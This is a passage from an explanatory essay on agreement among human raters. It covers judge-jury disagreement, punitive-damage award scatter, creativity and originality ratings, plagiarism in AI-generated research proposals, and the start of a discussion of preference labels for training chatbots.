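Under Kalven and Zeisel's explanation, a disagreement need not be a mistake by either the judge or the jury, although the calculations above count it as one. They asked judges why the jury had decided differently and concluded that the evidence accounted for about 54% of the disagreements and jurors' feelings about the law or the defendant for another 40%. They argued that these two causes work together. Jurors follow the evidence when it is clear, but when it is close, the doubt "liberates" them to decide according to their own values. On this "liberation" thesis, a jury that acquits a sympathetic defendant in a close case is contributing the community's sense of justice, which is one reason for having juries.

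The thesis depends on judges' ability to explain what jurors were thinking, which the newer study gives some reason to doubt. Judges predicted the jury's verdict correctly in 81% of trials, not far above the roughly 70% they would have got by always predicting a conviction. When they predicted an acquittal, the jury acquitted in only 53 of 77 trials.

Farrell and Givelber tested the thesis using jurors' ratings of how fair they thought the law and the legally correct outcome were, how much sympathy they felt for the defendant, and how worried they were about the consequences of a conviction. If the thesis is right, these ratings should best predict acquittals the judge disagreed with in cases the jurors found close. Farrell and Givelber detected no relationship in those cases. But jurors' doubts about the fairness of the law did predict such acquittals in cases the judge found close, which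 gives the thesis some support.

The most consistent predictor was the defendant's criminal record. Juries acquitted when the judge would have convicted in 30% of trials where the defendant had no record and 13.5% of trials where the defendant had one. Farrell and Givelber count a clean record as evidence and conclude that judges and juries weigh the same evidence differently. But a clean record can also make jurors sympathetic. Gastwirth and Sinclair found that judges in the 1950s were more likely to say the jury had felt sympathy when the defendant had no record. The difference in acquittals may therefore partly reflect sympathy.

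The test of sympathy is weaker still. Juries that convicted reported more sympathy than juries that acquitted, the reverse of what the thesis predicts. But jurors answered after the verdict, and convicting a defendant gives them more reason to feel sorry for him than acquitting him does. Farrell and Givelber acknowledge this possibility. They also accept that sympathy might make jurors see a case as close, in which case the jurors' answers would hide its influence.

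The judge may also be the one who is wrong. Judges see many guilty defendants and may become too ready to assume that the next one is guilty. Farrell and Givelber found that juries acquitted 44% of defendants who had refused a plea bargain because they said they were innocent, but only 21% of the others. Jurors would not normally have known why a defendant had refused, so this hints that acquittals often reflect real innocence, or at least a weak prosecution case. It doesn't show that juries recognise either one better than judges do, because once Farrell and Givelber allowed for other features of the trial, a claim of innocence predicted acquittals on which judge and jury agreed, but not acquittals by the jury alone.

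When judges and juries disagree because they apply different standards of proof, it is harder to say that either is wrong. "Beyond a reasonable doubt" has no agreed numerical meaning. If the law leaves jurors to decide how much doubt is reasonable, a stricter jury is setting the standard rather than misapplying it. Spencer's formulas do not apply to such disagreements, because they require a correct verdict that is independent of the jury.

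### Two juries for the same case

Both studies compare one jury with one judge in each case, so they do not show how often a second jury would have agreed with the first, or a second judge with the first judge. Agreement between juries is the more relevant measure of how repeatable lay judgments are. Two juries might agree more often than a judge and a jury do, since both juries would probably demand equally strong proof. They might also agree less often, because each jury is a different group of people.

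Direct evidence from real trials is scarce. In one experiment, three federal judges allowed two extra juries to sit through a series of trials alongside the real one. The members of one extra jury came at random from the jury pool, without questioning by the court or the lawyers, so any difference from the real jury's verdict could come from how the jurors were chosen as well as from chance. The extra juries also knew that their decisions would not send anyone to prison. Researchers can easily show one simulated trial to many mock juries, but the Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* cautions that the materials are generally fictional and much shorter than a real trial.

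In Kalven and Zeisel's data, 10% of juries deadlocked when the judge thought the case was close, compared with 2% when the evidence was clear and easy to follow. Jurors thus tended to disagree with one another in the same kinds of cases in which juries disagreed with judges. This is indirect evidence that two juries hearing the same case would probably also agree on most clear cases and split more often on close ones.

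Spencer's detailed estimates allow a rough calculation of how often two juries would reach the same verdict. In the model, an estimated 28% of defendants were not guilty. If juries convict 25% of those defendants and acquit 14% of the guilty ones, and make their mistakes independently, two juries would agree in about 72% of trials, with a kappa of about 0.35. Actual agreement is probably higher, because the same misleading witness would often mislead both juries.

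## Punitive damages: shared outrage, scattered awards

Juries that set a sum of money can differ by millions of dollars, whereas criminal juries can disagree only about whether to convict. One jury awarded a Dr Gore $4,000 in compensation because BMW had sold him a repainted car as new. It added $4 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and deter others. Feigenson (2003) reports in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* that another customer brought an identical claim and got no punitive damages. The second jury may have decided that BMW's conduct did not meet the legal test for punishment, so the two cases do not show how much juries differ when both want to punish.

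In *Shared outrage and erratic awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) asked many people about the same injuries. People largely agreed on how outrageous a company's behaviour was and how severely to punish it, but not on the dollar amount.

### Synthetic juries

*Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997), a companion article for lawyers, describes the method. The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. Each person read ten short cases in which an injured customer sued a company, and assumed that the court had already awarded $200,000 in compensation. The company was medium-sized in some versions and large in others, and the injury in four of the cases was either milder or more serious, for a total of 28 versions.

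One group of participants rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, and a second rated how much punishment it deserved, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group named a sum in dollars.

These people never met, so the researchers assembled "synthetic juries" by computer. For each version of a case, they drew twelve answers at random from one of the groups and took the median, or middle value, as the verdict. After doing this for all 28 versions, they drew 28 new juries and calculated the correlation between the two sets of verdicts. A correlation near 1 means the cases that got high verdicts the first time also did the second time. The researchers built 60 sets of juries for each question and compared every pair of sets. They also tried juries of thirty.

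| Question | Correlation, juries of 12 | Correlation, juries of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| How outrageous? | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| How much punishment? | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| How many dollars? | 0.42 | 0.80 |

In one case against a large company, the median award was $2 million, but 95% of the synthetic juries gave awards between $500,000 and $15 million.

Feigenson doubts that 0.42 is as weak as the researchers suggest, since scores on the law school admission test predict first-year grades about equally well. The 0.89 for punishment is a better comparison, because a test score and a year's grades measure different things, whereas these juries came from the same county and answered the same question about the same cases. Feigenson also argues that a scale with a top and a bottom produces more agreement by chance. That is true of exact matches, but two sets of random verdicts would have a correlation of about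 zero on any scale. A bounded scale does prevent anyone from giving an answer a hundred times higher than everyone else's. A few enormous awards can distort a correlation in dollars, and some of the gap may come from this.

When the researchers averaged punishment ratings within demographic groups, such as men and women or richer and poorer people, the groups ranked the cases almost identically, with a typical correlation of 0.99, although women gave slightly higher ratings than men, by about half a point for outrage. These averages hide differences between individuals. Feigenson points out that the correlation between two people's rankings was only about 0.5 to 0.6, which is fair agreement but far from unanimity. The researchers also warned that people might agree less about other wrongs, such as sexual harassment or racial discrimination.

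### Why the dollar awards scatter

Sunstein and colleagues explain the scatter using experiments on how people judge loudness and brightness. Psychologists sometimes ask people to give each sound a number, with no upper limit. Usually they first play a standard sound and assign it a number, called a modulus, to give everyone the same starting point. Without a modulus, people choose their own. One listener might call a sound 200 and a louder one 500, while another calls the same two sounds 10 and 25. Both judge the second sound to be two and a half times as loud as the first, but their numbers are far apart.

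Zero punitive damages has a clear meaning, but the dollar scale has no modulus, so jurors have no reference for what sum would express moderate disapproval of a company. Two jurors could therefore rank a set of wrongs identically and still differ twentyfold on every award. In court, each jury normally judges one case, so nobody can see whether it would set high or low awards across cases. The synthetic juries were also new for each case, so the correlation of 0.42 reflects jurors' different starting points as well as any disagreement about the cases.

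If this explanation is right, a reference point should reduce the scatter. Sunstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Michael Saks and others on compensation for pain and suffering. Awards varied much less when people first learned the average award for similar injuries, the range that covered most awards, or a few examples. This fits the explanation but supports it less than it seems to, because people who are unsure of a number tend to move towards any number they hear, including the sum the plaintiff's lawyer demands. A reference point can therefore produce agreement whether or not it is sensible.

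The dollar awards were noisier than the ratings, but they also reflected sensible distinctions that the ratings largely missed. Company size had no detectable effect on outrage or punishment ratings, yet the average award was about $1,010,000 against large companies and $526,000 against medium ones. Participants presumably thought that a large company needs a bigger fine to be punished equally. Although more severe injuries did not make the behaviour seem more outrageous, they raised punishment ratings slightly and increased the average award from about $728,000 to $1,171,000.

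### What deliberation does

Synthetic jurors cannot discuss a case. To test whether real discussion would curb extreme awards, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, in *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, put 3,048 people in Phoenix, Arizona, into 509 mock juries of six. Each jury considered one of fifteen injury cases. Jurors watched an actor read the case on video, read it themselves, and privately wrote down either a punishment rating from 0 to 8 or a sum in dollars. They then had 30 minutes to reach a unanimous verdict. Afterward, they repeated the private judgment and the group verdict using the other scale.

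The juries had more trouble agreeing on a dollar amount than on a rating. In the time allowed, 91% agreed on a rating and 82% on an amount. The main results cover the 401 juries that agreed on both. Excluding the others probably removed some of the sharpest disagreements, although the researchers report much the same pattern when they included every available answer.

| Injury | Median award, individuals | Median award, juries | Mean rating, individuals | Mean rating, juries |
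|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaman hurt by molten sulphur | $1,500,000 | $10,000,000 | 5.52 | 5.83 |
| Child swallowed allergy medicine | $1,000,000 | $4,000,000 | 5.15 | 5.28 |
| Driver hit by a train | $200,000 | $500,000 | 4.05 | 4.18 |
| Skin damaged by a baldness cure | $75,000 | $100,000 | 2.71 | 2.48 |
| Shopper fell when an escalator stopped | $0 | $0 | 1.36 | 1.13 |

Deliberation moved ratings away from the middle of the scale. Juries gave higher ratings than individuals did to cases the individuals thought serious, and lower ratings to cases they thought minor. Psychologists call this group polarisation and have seen it in many kinds of discussion. Dollar awards mostly rose, partly because an award cannot fall below zero. The researchers call this rise the "severity shift". Among juries that awarded anything, 83% awarded more than the median of their members' private awards, according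 to Feigenson. In 27% of cases, the jury's award was at least as high as the highest sum any member had written down.

Sunstein (2024), in *The outrage heuristic*, gives examples from the raw data. On one jury, three members had privately chosen $200,000, $300,000 and $2 million, and the other three had each chosen $10 million. The jury agreed on $15 million.

Part of the shift comes from using the median as the benchmark. A few very large awards pull the average well above the median, so a jury that just averaged its members' figures would also seem to have become more severe. But no kind of averaging can produce a verdict above every member's starting point. The researchers suggest that people who want to punish a company have an advantage in a discussion about dollars, because the scale has no upper limit and they can always ask for more.

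Feigenson offers a more favourable account. If most members of a jury want to punish the company, each probably has reasons that some of the others had not considered. Hearing those reasons could legitimately persuade everyone that the conduct was worse than it first seemed. This is plausible, and the experiment does not rule it out because nobody analysed what the jurors said. However, Schkade and colleagues cite earlier work by David Myers in which people's views became more extreme after they saw what others thought, without any discussion. Good arguments are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The reasons a jury hears also depend on which side had the majority at the start, so good discussions could lead two juries further apart on the same case.

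### Whether juries were more erratic than individuals

Schkade and colleagues conclude that deliberation made awards less predictable, but whether that is right depends on how one measures the spread. In the sulphur case, the middle 80% of awards ran from $150,000 to $15 million for individuals and from $1 million to $50 million for juries. The juries' range is much wider in dollars but narrower as a ratio, since the top is 50 times the bottom, compared with 100 times for individuals. Measured by ratio, juries were more predictable than individuals in this case and in the other serious cases.

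It is fairer to compare a jury with six people who never discuss the case, since combining six answers reduces the scatter even without discussion. Feigenson reports that the awards of deliberating juries were more spread out, relative to their median, than the averages of six private awards drawn at random. Higher awards explain some of the extra spread, because dollar answers usually vary more as they get larger, but not all of it.

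Agreement between deliberating juries still depended heavily on the scale. When the researchers drew one jury at random for each case and compared it with another, the correlation was 0.69 for punishment ratings and 0.24 for dollars. Both correlations are lower than those for the synthetic juries, but the deliberating juries had half as many members and considered partly different cases, so the drop does not measure the effect of discussion.

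Schkade and colleagues square the 0.24 and conclude that differences between cases explain only 6% of the variation in dollar awards and the rest is noise. This overstates the noise, because squaring gives the share of the variation in one set of verdicts that another set can predict. When both sets are equally noisy samples from the same population, the correlation itself estimates the share that comes from the cases, as the intraclass correlation does. That share is about 24% for dollars and 69% for punishment, which is still a large difference.

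Juries that gave identical punishment ratings still awarded very different sums, which is the most direct evidence for the missing reference point. Ninety juries chose a 4, labelled "substantial" punishment on the form, and the middle 80% of their awards ran from $200,000 to $5 million. Among the twelve juries that chose the maximum of 8, the range was $1 million to $100 million. Some of this variation could come from differences between the cases, but the researchers had given all the companies similar profits and all the plaintiffs the same compensation. Only the 63 juries that chose 0 agreed closely, and nearly all of them awarded nothing, since zero is the one point that means the same on both scales.

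### The critics

Exxon funded both experiments. According to Vidmar's *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (2004), it was also appealing a $5.3 billion award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and it cited the research in its own litigation. The researchers thanked Exxon openly and said it bore no responsibility for their analysis. Vidmar and Feigenson both chose to judge the work on its merits, which seems fair, but Exxon's interest in the outcome is a good reason to look for support from other research. Feigenson notes that other researchers had found shifts similar to the severity shift.

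Vidmar objects that the experiments were far from real trials. The cases were very short and left out things a jury would normally hear, such as the defendant's proposal for the size of the award. In Vidmar's view, the information overwhelmingly favoured the plaintiff. The Phoenix cases did include a paragraph of closing argument from each side, but a real trial provides much more.

One-sided information probably made the awards too high. It is less likely to explain why people agreed about punishment but disagreed about dollars, because both sets of answers came from the same materials. The missing proposals are a bigger problem, because a reference point in dollars might have narrowed the spread. Sunstein and colleagues had acknowledged this in their first study. They replied that such numbers could make awards more or less predictable, depending on whether anyone could foresee which number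 a jury would adopt. They also replied that a plaintiff's demand is a poor guide to the right punishment.

The choice of cases was also unusual. Feigenson cites a RAND study of four counties, where business disputes produced 47% of punitive awards, deliberate wrongs such as assault 36%, and product liability less than 5%. In Florida, Vidmar and a colleague counted only about 23 punitive awards a year from 1989 to 1998, and nearly a quarter were modest awards against impaired drivers. Jurors in a fraud case might find it easier to choose a sum, because the amount the defendant took is an obvious starting point.

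Real awards also look more orderly. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues found in 1997 that the size of the compensatory award predicted the punitive award fairly well. They used the logarithm of each award, which treats an increase from $100,000 to $1 million as equal to one from $1 million to $10 million. Sunstein and colleagues accepted the finding but replied that defendants "live in a world of dollars, not of log dollars". A prediction can be quite accurate in logarithms and still leave a company unsure whether it will owe $1 million or $10 million.

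The two findings are also compatible because real compensation varies enormously, so its size helps a lot in predicting which punitive awards will be large. The experiments fixed compensation at $200,000 and measured only the remaining variation. As with the disputed and unrelated pairs of songs, agreement looks better when the cases differ more. The experiments come closer to testing whether two juries would treat the same defendant alike, while Eisenberg's study comes closer to testing whether awards follow any pattern at all.

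### Ratings in place of dollars

Sunstein and colleagues suggest that jurors could rate how much punishment a defendant deserves, and a formula could then convert the rating into money. They tested the idea on their Texas data, using the median award from everyone who had judged a case as the community's view. In 25 of the 28 versions, converting juries' punishment ratings with a formula came closer to that median than having juries name a sum. In the typical version, the error was more than twice as large when juries named a sum. The real advantage is probably smaller, because the researchers fitted the formula to the same cases they tested it on, as Yuan and colleagues did with their cutoff for songs.

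The formula works by converting everyone's blame ratings into money at the same rate, but that rate may not be right. The researchers proposed setting it using either a large public survey or experts who know how a fine would affect a company, and these could lead to very different awards for the same rating. The formula also has to account for whatever the ratings leave out, such as company size. In their test, the researchers needed separate formulas for medium and large companies.

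Replacing jurors with judges would not by itself supply a reference point. Harvard Law School's *Punitive Damages*, a summary of a 2002 book that collects this research, reports that judges made many of the same errors as jurors, though they did better in some areas. A judge who has seen many awards can compare a new case with them, but one who has not must choose a number much as a juror does.

Yes-or-no judgments also depend on a personal cutoff, as they did for the song listeners. AI raters could agree closely on which of two answers is more harmful and still disagree about whether the system should refuse to give either. Asking only for rankings or ratings would make the labels more consistent, but the developer would then have to choose the cutoff.

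Even on a bounded scale, people's ratings depend partly on which other cases they have seen. Every participant in Texas judged the first case alone before seeing the other nine. People tended to place a case near the middle of the scale when they saw it alone. Serious wrongs looked more serious, and mild ones milder, when people saw them among other cases. Jurors normally see only one case, so Sunstein and colleagues also suggested asking them to rank it among a set of examples chosen in advance. Whoever chose the examples would then have some influence over the punishment, because the same conduct can rank near the top of a mild set and near the bottom of a severe one.

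## Originality ratings by experts and by the public

Whether a poem seems original also depends on what else a person has read. When a developer asks raters to score a model's answers for originality, some may judge whether an answer was copied, others whether anything like it existed before, and others only whether they have seen anything like it.

A work can be original in one of these senses but not in another. If two poets independently write the same poem, neither has copied, but the later poem is not new to the world. It is new to a rater only if that rater has not read the earlier one.

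The Supreme Court's opinion in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a dispute about the white pages of a telephone directory, gives the example of two poets who write identical poems without knowing of each other. Both poems are original in copyright law, because the Court requires only that the author created the work independently and that it has at least a minimal degree of creativity. The threshold for creativity is very low, although the directory's alphabetical list of names and numbers did not meet it. Ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 are of little use for this test, since a dull poem rated 2 can pass it, while a poem rated 7 fails if its author copied it from a book none of the raters had read.

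### Consensual assessment

Most psychologists who study creativity say that a creative work is both new and suited to its purpose, but nobody has found a checklist of features that identifies such works. In 1982 Teresa Amabile published a method that manages without one, the consensual assessment technique. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, describe how it works:

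1. The researcher gives everyone the same open-ended task. In a common version, people get cardboard, glue and coloured paper shapes, and have about 15 minutes to make a silly collage.
2. The researcher recruits judges who know the field well enough to have their own sense of what is creative in it. They don't have to be good at making collages.
3. The judges work alone, without training or a definition of creativity. Each sees the collages in a different random order and rates them against one another, not against great art.
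4. If the task is new, the judges also rate technical skill and visual appeal, so that the researcher can check whether "creative" just means "well made" or "likeable".
5. The researcher calculates the reliability of the whole panel, using the Spearman-Brown formula or Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that gives very similar results. If reliability is at least 0.70, each collage's average rating becomes its score.

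Hennessey and colleagues treat this reliability as validity by definition, because they consider a collage creative if appropriate judges independently agree that it is. That is coherent if the panel defines creativity instead of measuring it, but the result then depends entirely on who counts as an appropriate judge, and agreement cannot settle that. Haiying Long led a review of 84 studies that used the technique and found that their procedures vary widely and do not necessarily prove its validity, according to the University of Kansas' *Study finds common creativity assessment in education may not be completely valid*.

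The judges usually know very little about who made the works. In one of Hennessey's experiments, students rated collages by children and adults. Some were told the makers' real ages, some were told the reverse, and some were told nothing. Students who were told ages, true or false, gave higher ratings than those who weren't. The experiment had only 33 judges and the result was unexpected, but it resembles the image experiments in which a fact about a picture's origin changed how people rated it.

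### Poems and stories

Experts are expensive and hard to recruit, so researchers would like to use students instead. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) tested whether students could replace experts in rating 205 haiku about science fiction, which college students had written in ten minutes. Ten published poets and 106 other students rated the poems for creativity. In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009) made the same comparison for 203 very short stories, with ten published writers as the experts.

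| | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of 10 experts | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Reliability of 106 students | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Reliability of 10 students | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Correlation between experts and all students | 0.22 | 0.71 |

The students' average ratings of the poems look more reliable than the poets' only because there were so many students. Running the Spearman-Brown formula backwards gives a reliability of about 0.33 for a single poet and 0.12 for a single student. Roughly an eighth of the variation in one student's ratings therefore reflects a view that the other students share. Averaging over 106 students shrinks the other 88% to less than 1% of the original variation, so the shared part makes up most of what remains.

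Cseh and Jeffries (2019) warn in *A Scattered CAT* that using more than about ten judges can inflate the apparent consensus. "Inflate" isn't quite the right word, because the average of 106 students is repeatable, and another 106 from the same university would probably rank the poems in nearly the same order. But 0.94 doesn't mean that any two students agree, or that their ranking is correct.

Small panels of students are much less predictable. For *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* (2013), Kaufman, Baer and colleagues drew 100 random panels of ten from the students who had rated the stories. The panels' reliability ranged from 0.35 to 0.75, and their correlation with the experts from 0.22 to 0.76. A researcher with only one such panel could have concluded either that students were decent substitutes for experts or that they were useless.

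Adding students would not have brought their ranking of the poems much closer to the poets'. Individual error lowers the correlation between two panels, and a standard correction estimates what the correlation would be without it:

**corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of panel 1 × reliability of panel 2)**

The correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.22 / √(0.83 × 0.94), or about 0.25, for the poems and about 0.77 for the stories. Even with unlimited numbers of students and poets, the two groups would rank the poems very differently.

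Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the students did better on stories than on poems because most people read some fiction but little poetry. That is plausible, though films don't fit this explanation well. Students watch plenty of films, yet their ratings correlated with professional critics' at only 0.43 in an earlier comparison. The film ratings may have been about quality in general, which could explain the difference.

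The poets also gave lower ratings than the students, averaging 3.09 against 4.47, but probably not because they were harsher. The printed instructions were to use a scale from 1 to 6 and spread the poems roughly evenly over it, which would give both groups an average near 3.5. One poem averaged 6.88 among the students, which is impossible on that scale, so they may have used a longer one. The correlation of 0.22 would be unaffected, because correlations don't depend on the length of the scale.

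### Partial expertise and training

People with some relevant background agreed with the experts far more closely than the students did. On the stories, the average ratings of nine English teachers correlated with the experts' at 0.86, and those of twelve students who worked on creativity research correlated at 0.91. Cseh and Jeffries describe the wider evidence on expertise as mixed. In one comparison of fashion illustrations, for example, three novices agreed with one another about as well as three experts did.

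Training may also help. Kaufman, Baer and Cole describe an experiment in which Dollinger and Shafran (2005) had five people with psychology backgrounds study drawings alongside experts' scores. The five then rated 20 other drawings, and their ratings correlated at about 0.9 with those of artists. The experiment had no untrained group for comparison, so training may not fully explain the high correlation.

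AI developers do something similar when they put scored examples in their guidelines for raters. Raters who learn from the examples can better substitute for whoever scored them, but their ratings are no longer independent evidence of what the public thinks.

### New mousetraps

A creativity rating combines novelty with other qualities. In a second experiment in *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*, 15 professional engineers, 31 first-year engineering students and 274 psychology students looked at pictures of five mousetraps and rated novelty separately.

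The psychology students' novelty ratings had a reliability of 0.94 for the whole group, but an average of only 0.48 for random panels of ten. The whole group's average novelty ratings had almost no correlation with the engineers', while the engineering students' ratings correlated with the engineers' at 0.71. On whether the traps would work, the psychology students' ratings correlated with the engineers' at 0.79. This makes sense because a picture can show how a trap catches a mouse but not how many similar traps already exist.

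With only five designs, though, any of these correlations could be far off by chance. Kaufman and colleagues also cite some evidence in the other direction. In a 1996 study of student art by Hekkert and van Wieringen, experts' ratings correlated with those of interested lay people for originality but not for craftsmanship or quality.

### Readers of AI-written prose

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared expert and lay readers of AI-written literary prose. Three AI models from 2024 and graduates of leading American creative-writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. In one condition, the researchers gave the models instructions and examples. In the other, they first fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on an author's complete works.

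Readers saw one human passage and one AI passage without knowing which was which. They chose the one closer to the author's style and the one that was better written. The expert readers were 28 people with creative-writing degrees, who had also written the human passages but never judged their own. The lay readers were 516 college-educated people recruited online. Chakrabarty and colleagues report most preferences as odds ratios, which are easier to understand as percentages:

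| | Experts choosing AI | Experts' kappa | Lay readers choosing AI | Lay readers' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Instructions only: style** | 29% | 0.58 | 51% | 0.10 |
| **Instructions only: quality** | 27% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.08 |
| **Fine-tuned: style** | 74% | 0.54 | 80% | 0.26 |
| **Fine-tuned: quality** | 58% | 0.67 | 70% | 0.12 |

Lay readers thought the fine-tuned model wrote better 70% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.12. Kappa can be low even when readers share a strong preference. If every reader picked the AI passage 70% of the time regardless of what the two passages were like, any two readers would agree on 58% of pairs, but kappa would be zero because that much agreement is expected by chance. The 70% is good evidence of which kind of writing these readers liked, but one reader's choice is a poor label for a particular pair.

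A shared dislike of machine-sounding prose can't be the main reason the experts agreed with one another more than lay readers did. Fine-tuning the models removed most of the detectable signs of machine writing, yet the experts' kappa for quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67. Their training may still have contributed to their agreement by teaching them to dislike the same things. When the models had only instructions, the experts were less likely to choose a passage the more confidently an AI-detection program identified it as machine-written, partly because of clichés. This effect was much weaker among lay readers.

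Nobody asked these readers about originality. A passage that matches an author's style perfectly is in one sense less original, and the readers could tell whether a good sentence came from one of the author's books only if they remembered it.

### Reviewers of research ideas

Scientists who review ideas in their own field should be better placed than the public to notice borrowing. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si and colleagues (2024) had 79 researchers review proposals for work on language models without knowing who had written them. Ideas written by human experts averaged 4.84 out of 10 for novelty, and ideas from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 5.64. Ideas that a person had picked from the system's output averaged 5.81. The model is now several generations old, so these scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

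To measure agreement, Si and colleagues randomly split the reviewers of each idea into two halves. They used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked how often the other half put those ideas on the same side. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The same measure gave 66.0% for reviewers at a large machine-learning conference in 2021 and 71.9% for another in 2024, but those reviewers judged finished papers with results. The 56.1% seems to come from the overall scores, so agreement about novelty itself may have been higher or lower.

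In 80 of the 298 reviews, the reviewer linked to an existing paper to argue that the idea was not new. Si and colleagues take this as a sign of careful reviewing. In the other reviews, the reviewer may have searched and found nothing, or may have relied on memory. Reviewers spent an average of 32 minutes on each review, which leaves little time for a search.

### Looking for the source

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told 13 expert researchers to assume that AI-written proposals and papers were plagiarised and to look for the sources. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals made with Si and colleagues' system, four example proposals that Si and colleagues had published, and ten papers by another system, the AI Scientist. A score of 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a score of 4 meant that much of it came from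 two or three earlier papers without credit.

Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the supposed sources' authors. Twelve of the 50 documents (24%) scored 4 or 5 with those authors' confirmation. Including cases where the authors could not be reached, 18 (36%) did.

One of the 12 was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a proposal that Si and colleagues had shown as an example. Each part of its method corresponded to part of a 2023 paper but had a new name. For instance, the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" had become a "resonance graph". Si and colleagues' reviewers had not noticed the overlap.

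People who are told to find plagiarism may see too much of it. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the expert's score by two points or more. These researchers aren't neutral either, since they have some reason to see their own work in other people's proposals. Gupta and Pruthi didn't have anyone search for the sources of human-written proposals, so the 24% doesn't show that AI systems borrow more than people do. It also isn't a rate of copyright infringement, because a research method is an idea, and copyright protects only expression.

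### Agreement from shared ignorance

These results suggest that raters who have not seen the source of a work cannot tell that it is derivative, so their agreement that it is original may only show that none of them knows the source. Suppose a proposal copies an obscure paper that 5% of qualified reviewers have read, and that everyone else thinks the idea is new. Two reviewers will both call it original 90% of the time, and a panel of ten will do so unanimously 60% of the time. When somebody recognises the source, the vote will usually still be 9–1 for "original", so a majority vote will almost never detect the copying.

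Averaging can't remove this error, because everyone who doesn't know the source makes it. Larger panels can still help if the developer lets one documented source override any number of votes. The chance that at least one reviewer knows the source rises from 40% with ten reviewers to 87% with forty.

Gupta and Pruthi's tests of AI models provide the best evidence that having the source matters, because the same models did the task with and without it. The researchers had GPT-4o disguise the ideas of 480 published papers as new proposals. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o received a proposal together with its source, each recognised the plagiarism about 89% of the time. From memory alone, Claude succeeded 1.3% of the time and GPT-4o 32.7%. When they could search a database of papers, their success rates rose to 51.3% and 68.5%. Finding the source was harder for them than comparing it with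 the proposal. However, every proposal in the test was plagiarised, so a model that called everything plagiarism when it had the source would have scored 100%.

The evidence about people is harder to interpret because Gupta and Pruthi's experts were both suspicious and better informed, and either could explain why they caught a proposal that earlier reviewers had missed. Researchers could test this better by asking reviewers to rate a proposal's novelty, showing half of them its source and the other half an unrelated paper from the same field, and then asking everyone to rate the proposal again.

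"Cannot tell" is also too strong, because a reader can suspect borrowing from a stale phrase or a sudden change in style, and a specialist may know that an idea is familiar without remembering its source. Shared ignorance does not explain the research reviews, since those reviewers hardly agreed at all. It fits the mousetrap ratings somewhat better, since the psychology students' average ratings for novelty were repeatable but almost unrelated to the engineers', though any two students would have agreed only weakly. The low correlation on the poems could just as well reflect a difference in taste.

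Jurors in a copyright case can compare the two works because the plaintiff brings the earlier one to court. In a music case, they may still need a musicologist to tell them whether both songs took a phrase from older music. A rater who sees only a model's answer has nothing to compare it with. The developer could supply likely sources, but this might lead raters to see more similarity, since the experiments with image pairs suggest that people who hear that a work is a copy tend to find it more similar to the original.

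### When the audience is the standard

Lay ratings are easier to defend when the goal is to predict how an audience will respond. Kaufman and colleagues compare the students with the voters for popular film awards, whose choices often differ from the Academy's. A studio that wants to predict ticket sales may do better with the popular vote. A publisher who wants to know whether a story will feel fresh should ask people who might read it. Readers who have never seen anything like it will enjoy the surprise even if an obscure writer has already published something similar.

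Chakrabarty and colleagues make a legal argument of this kind. Fair use depends partly on the effect on the market for the original work, and most book buyers do not have creative-writing degrees, so the lay readers' 70% preference for the fine-tuned model's writing should count for more here than the experts' 58%. But the readers compared the AI's writing with that of people imitating a famous author, not with the author's own. They also didn't know which passages a machine had written, whereas a buyer might know. The result shows that the AI could compete with human imitators, which is only indirect evidence that it would take sales from the author's own books.

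The panel also has to resemble the audience. Students who rate haiku for course credit are not typical of people who choose to read poetry, whose tastes may be closer to the poets'. In an earlier study by Kaufman and colleagues, gifted high-school students with a strong interest in writing rated poems, and their ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.78.

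## Preference comparisons used to train language models

Chatbot developers mostly ask raters to choose between two answers, as the readers of literary prose did, and less often to score one. Raters who choose don't have to pick a number without a reference point, as jurors do when they set dollar awards. But a choice doesn't show how many other people would have chosen differently, and training can make a model almost always give the kind of answer that only a slim majority prefers.

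### From a choice to a reward

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give an example from a dataset of such comparisons. Someone asked a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was a 356-word numbered list of factors, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on personal preference.

Raters who compare two answers start from the developer's instructions. OpenAI published the ones it used to evaluate InstructGPT, an early chatbot-like model, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Answers should be helpful, truthful and harmless, and not "overly long or rambling". In borderline cases, raters should consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. Raters put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.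 Anthropic gave its raters less guidance and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Under either approach, raters still have to judge for themselves whether a long answer is thorough or rambling.

The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B:

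**P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))**

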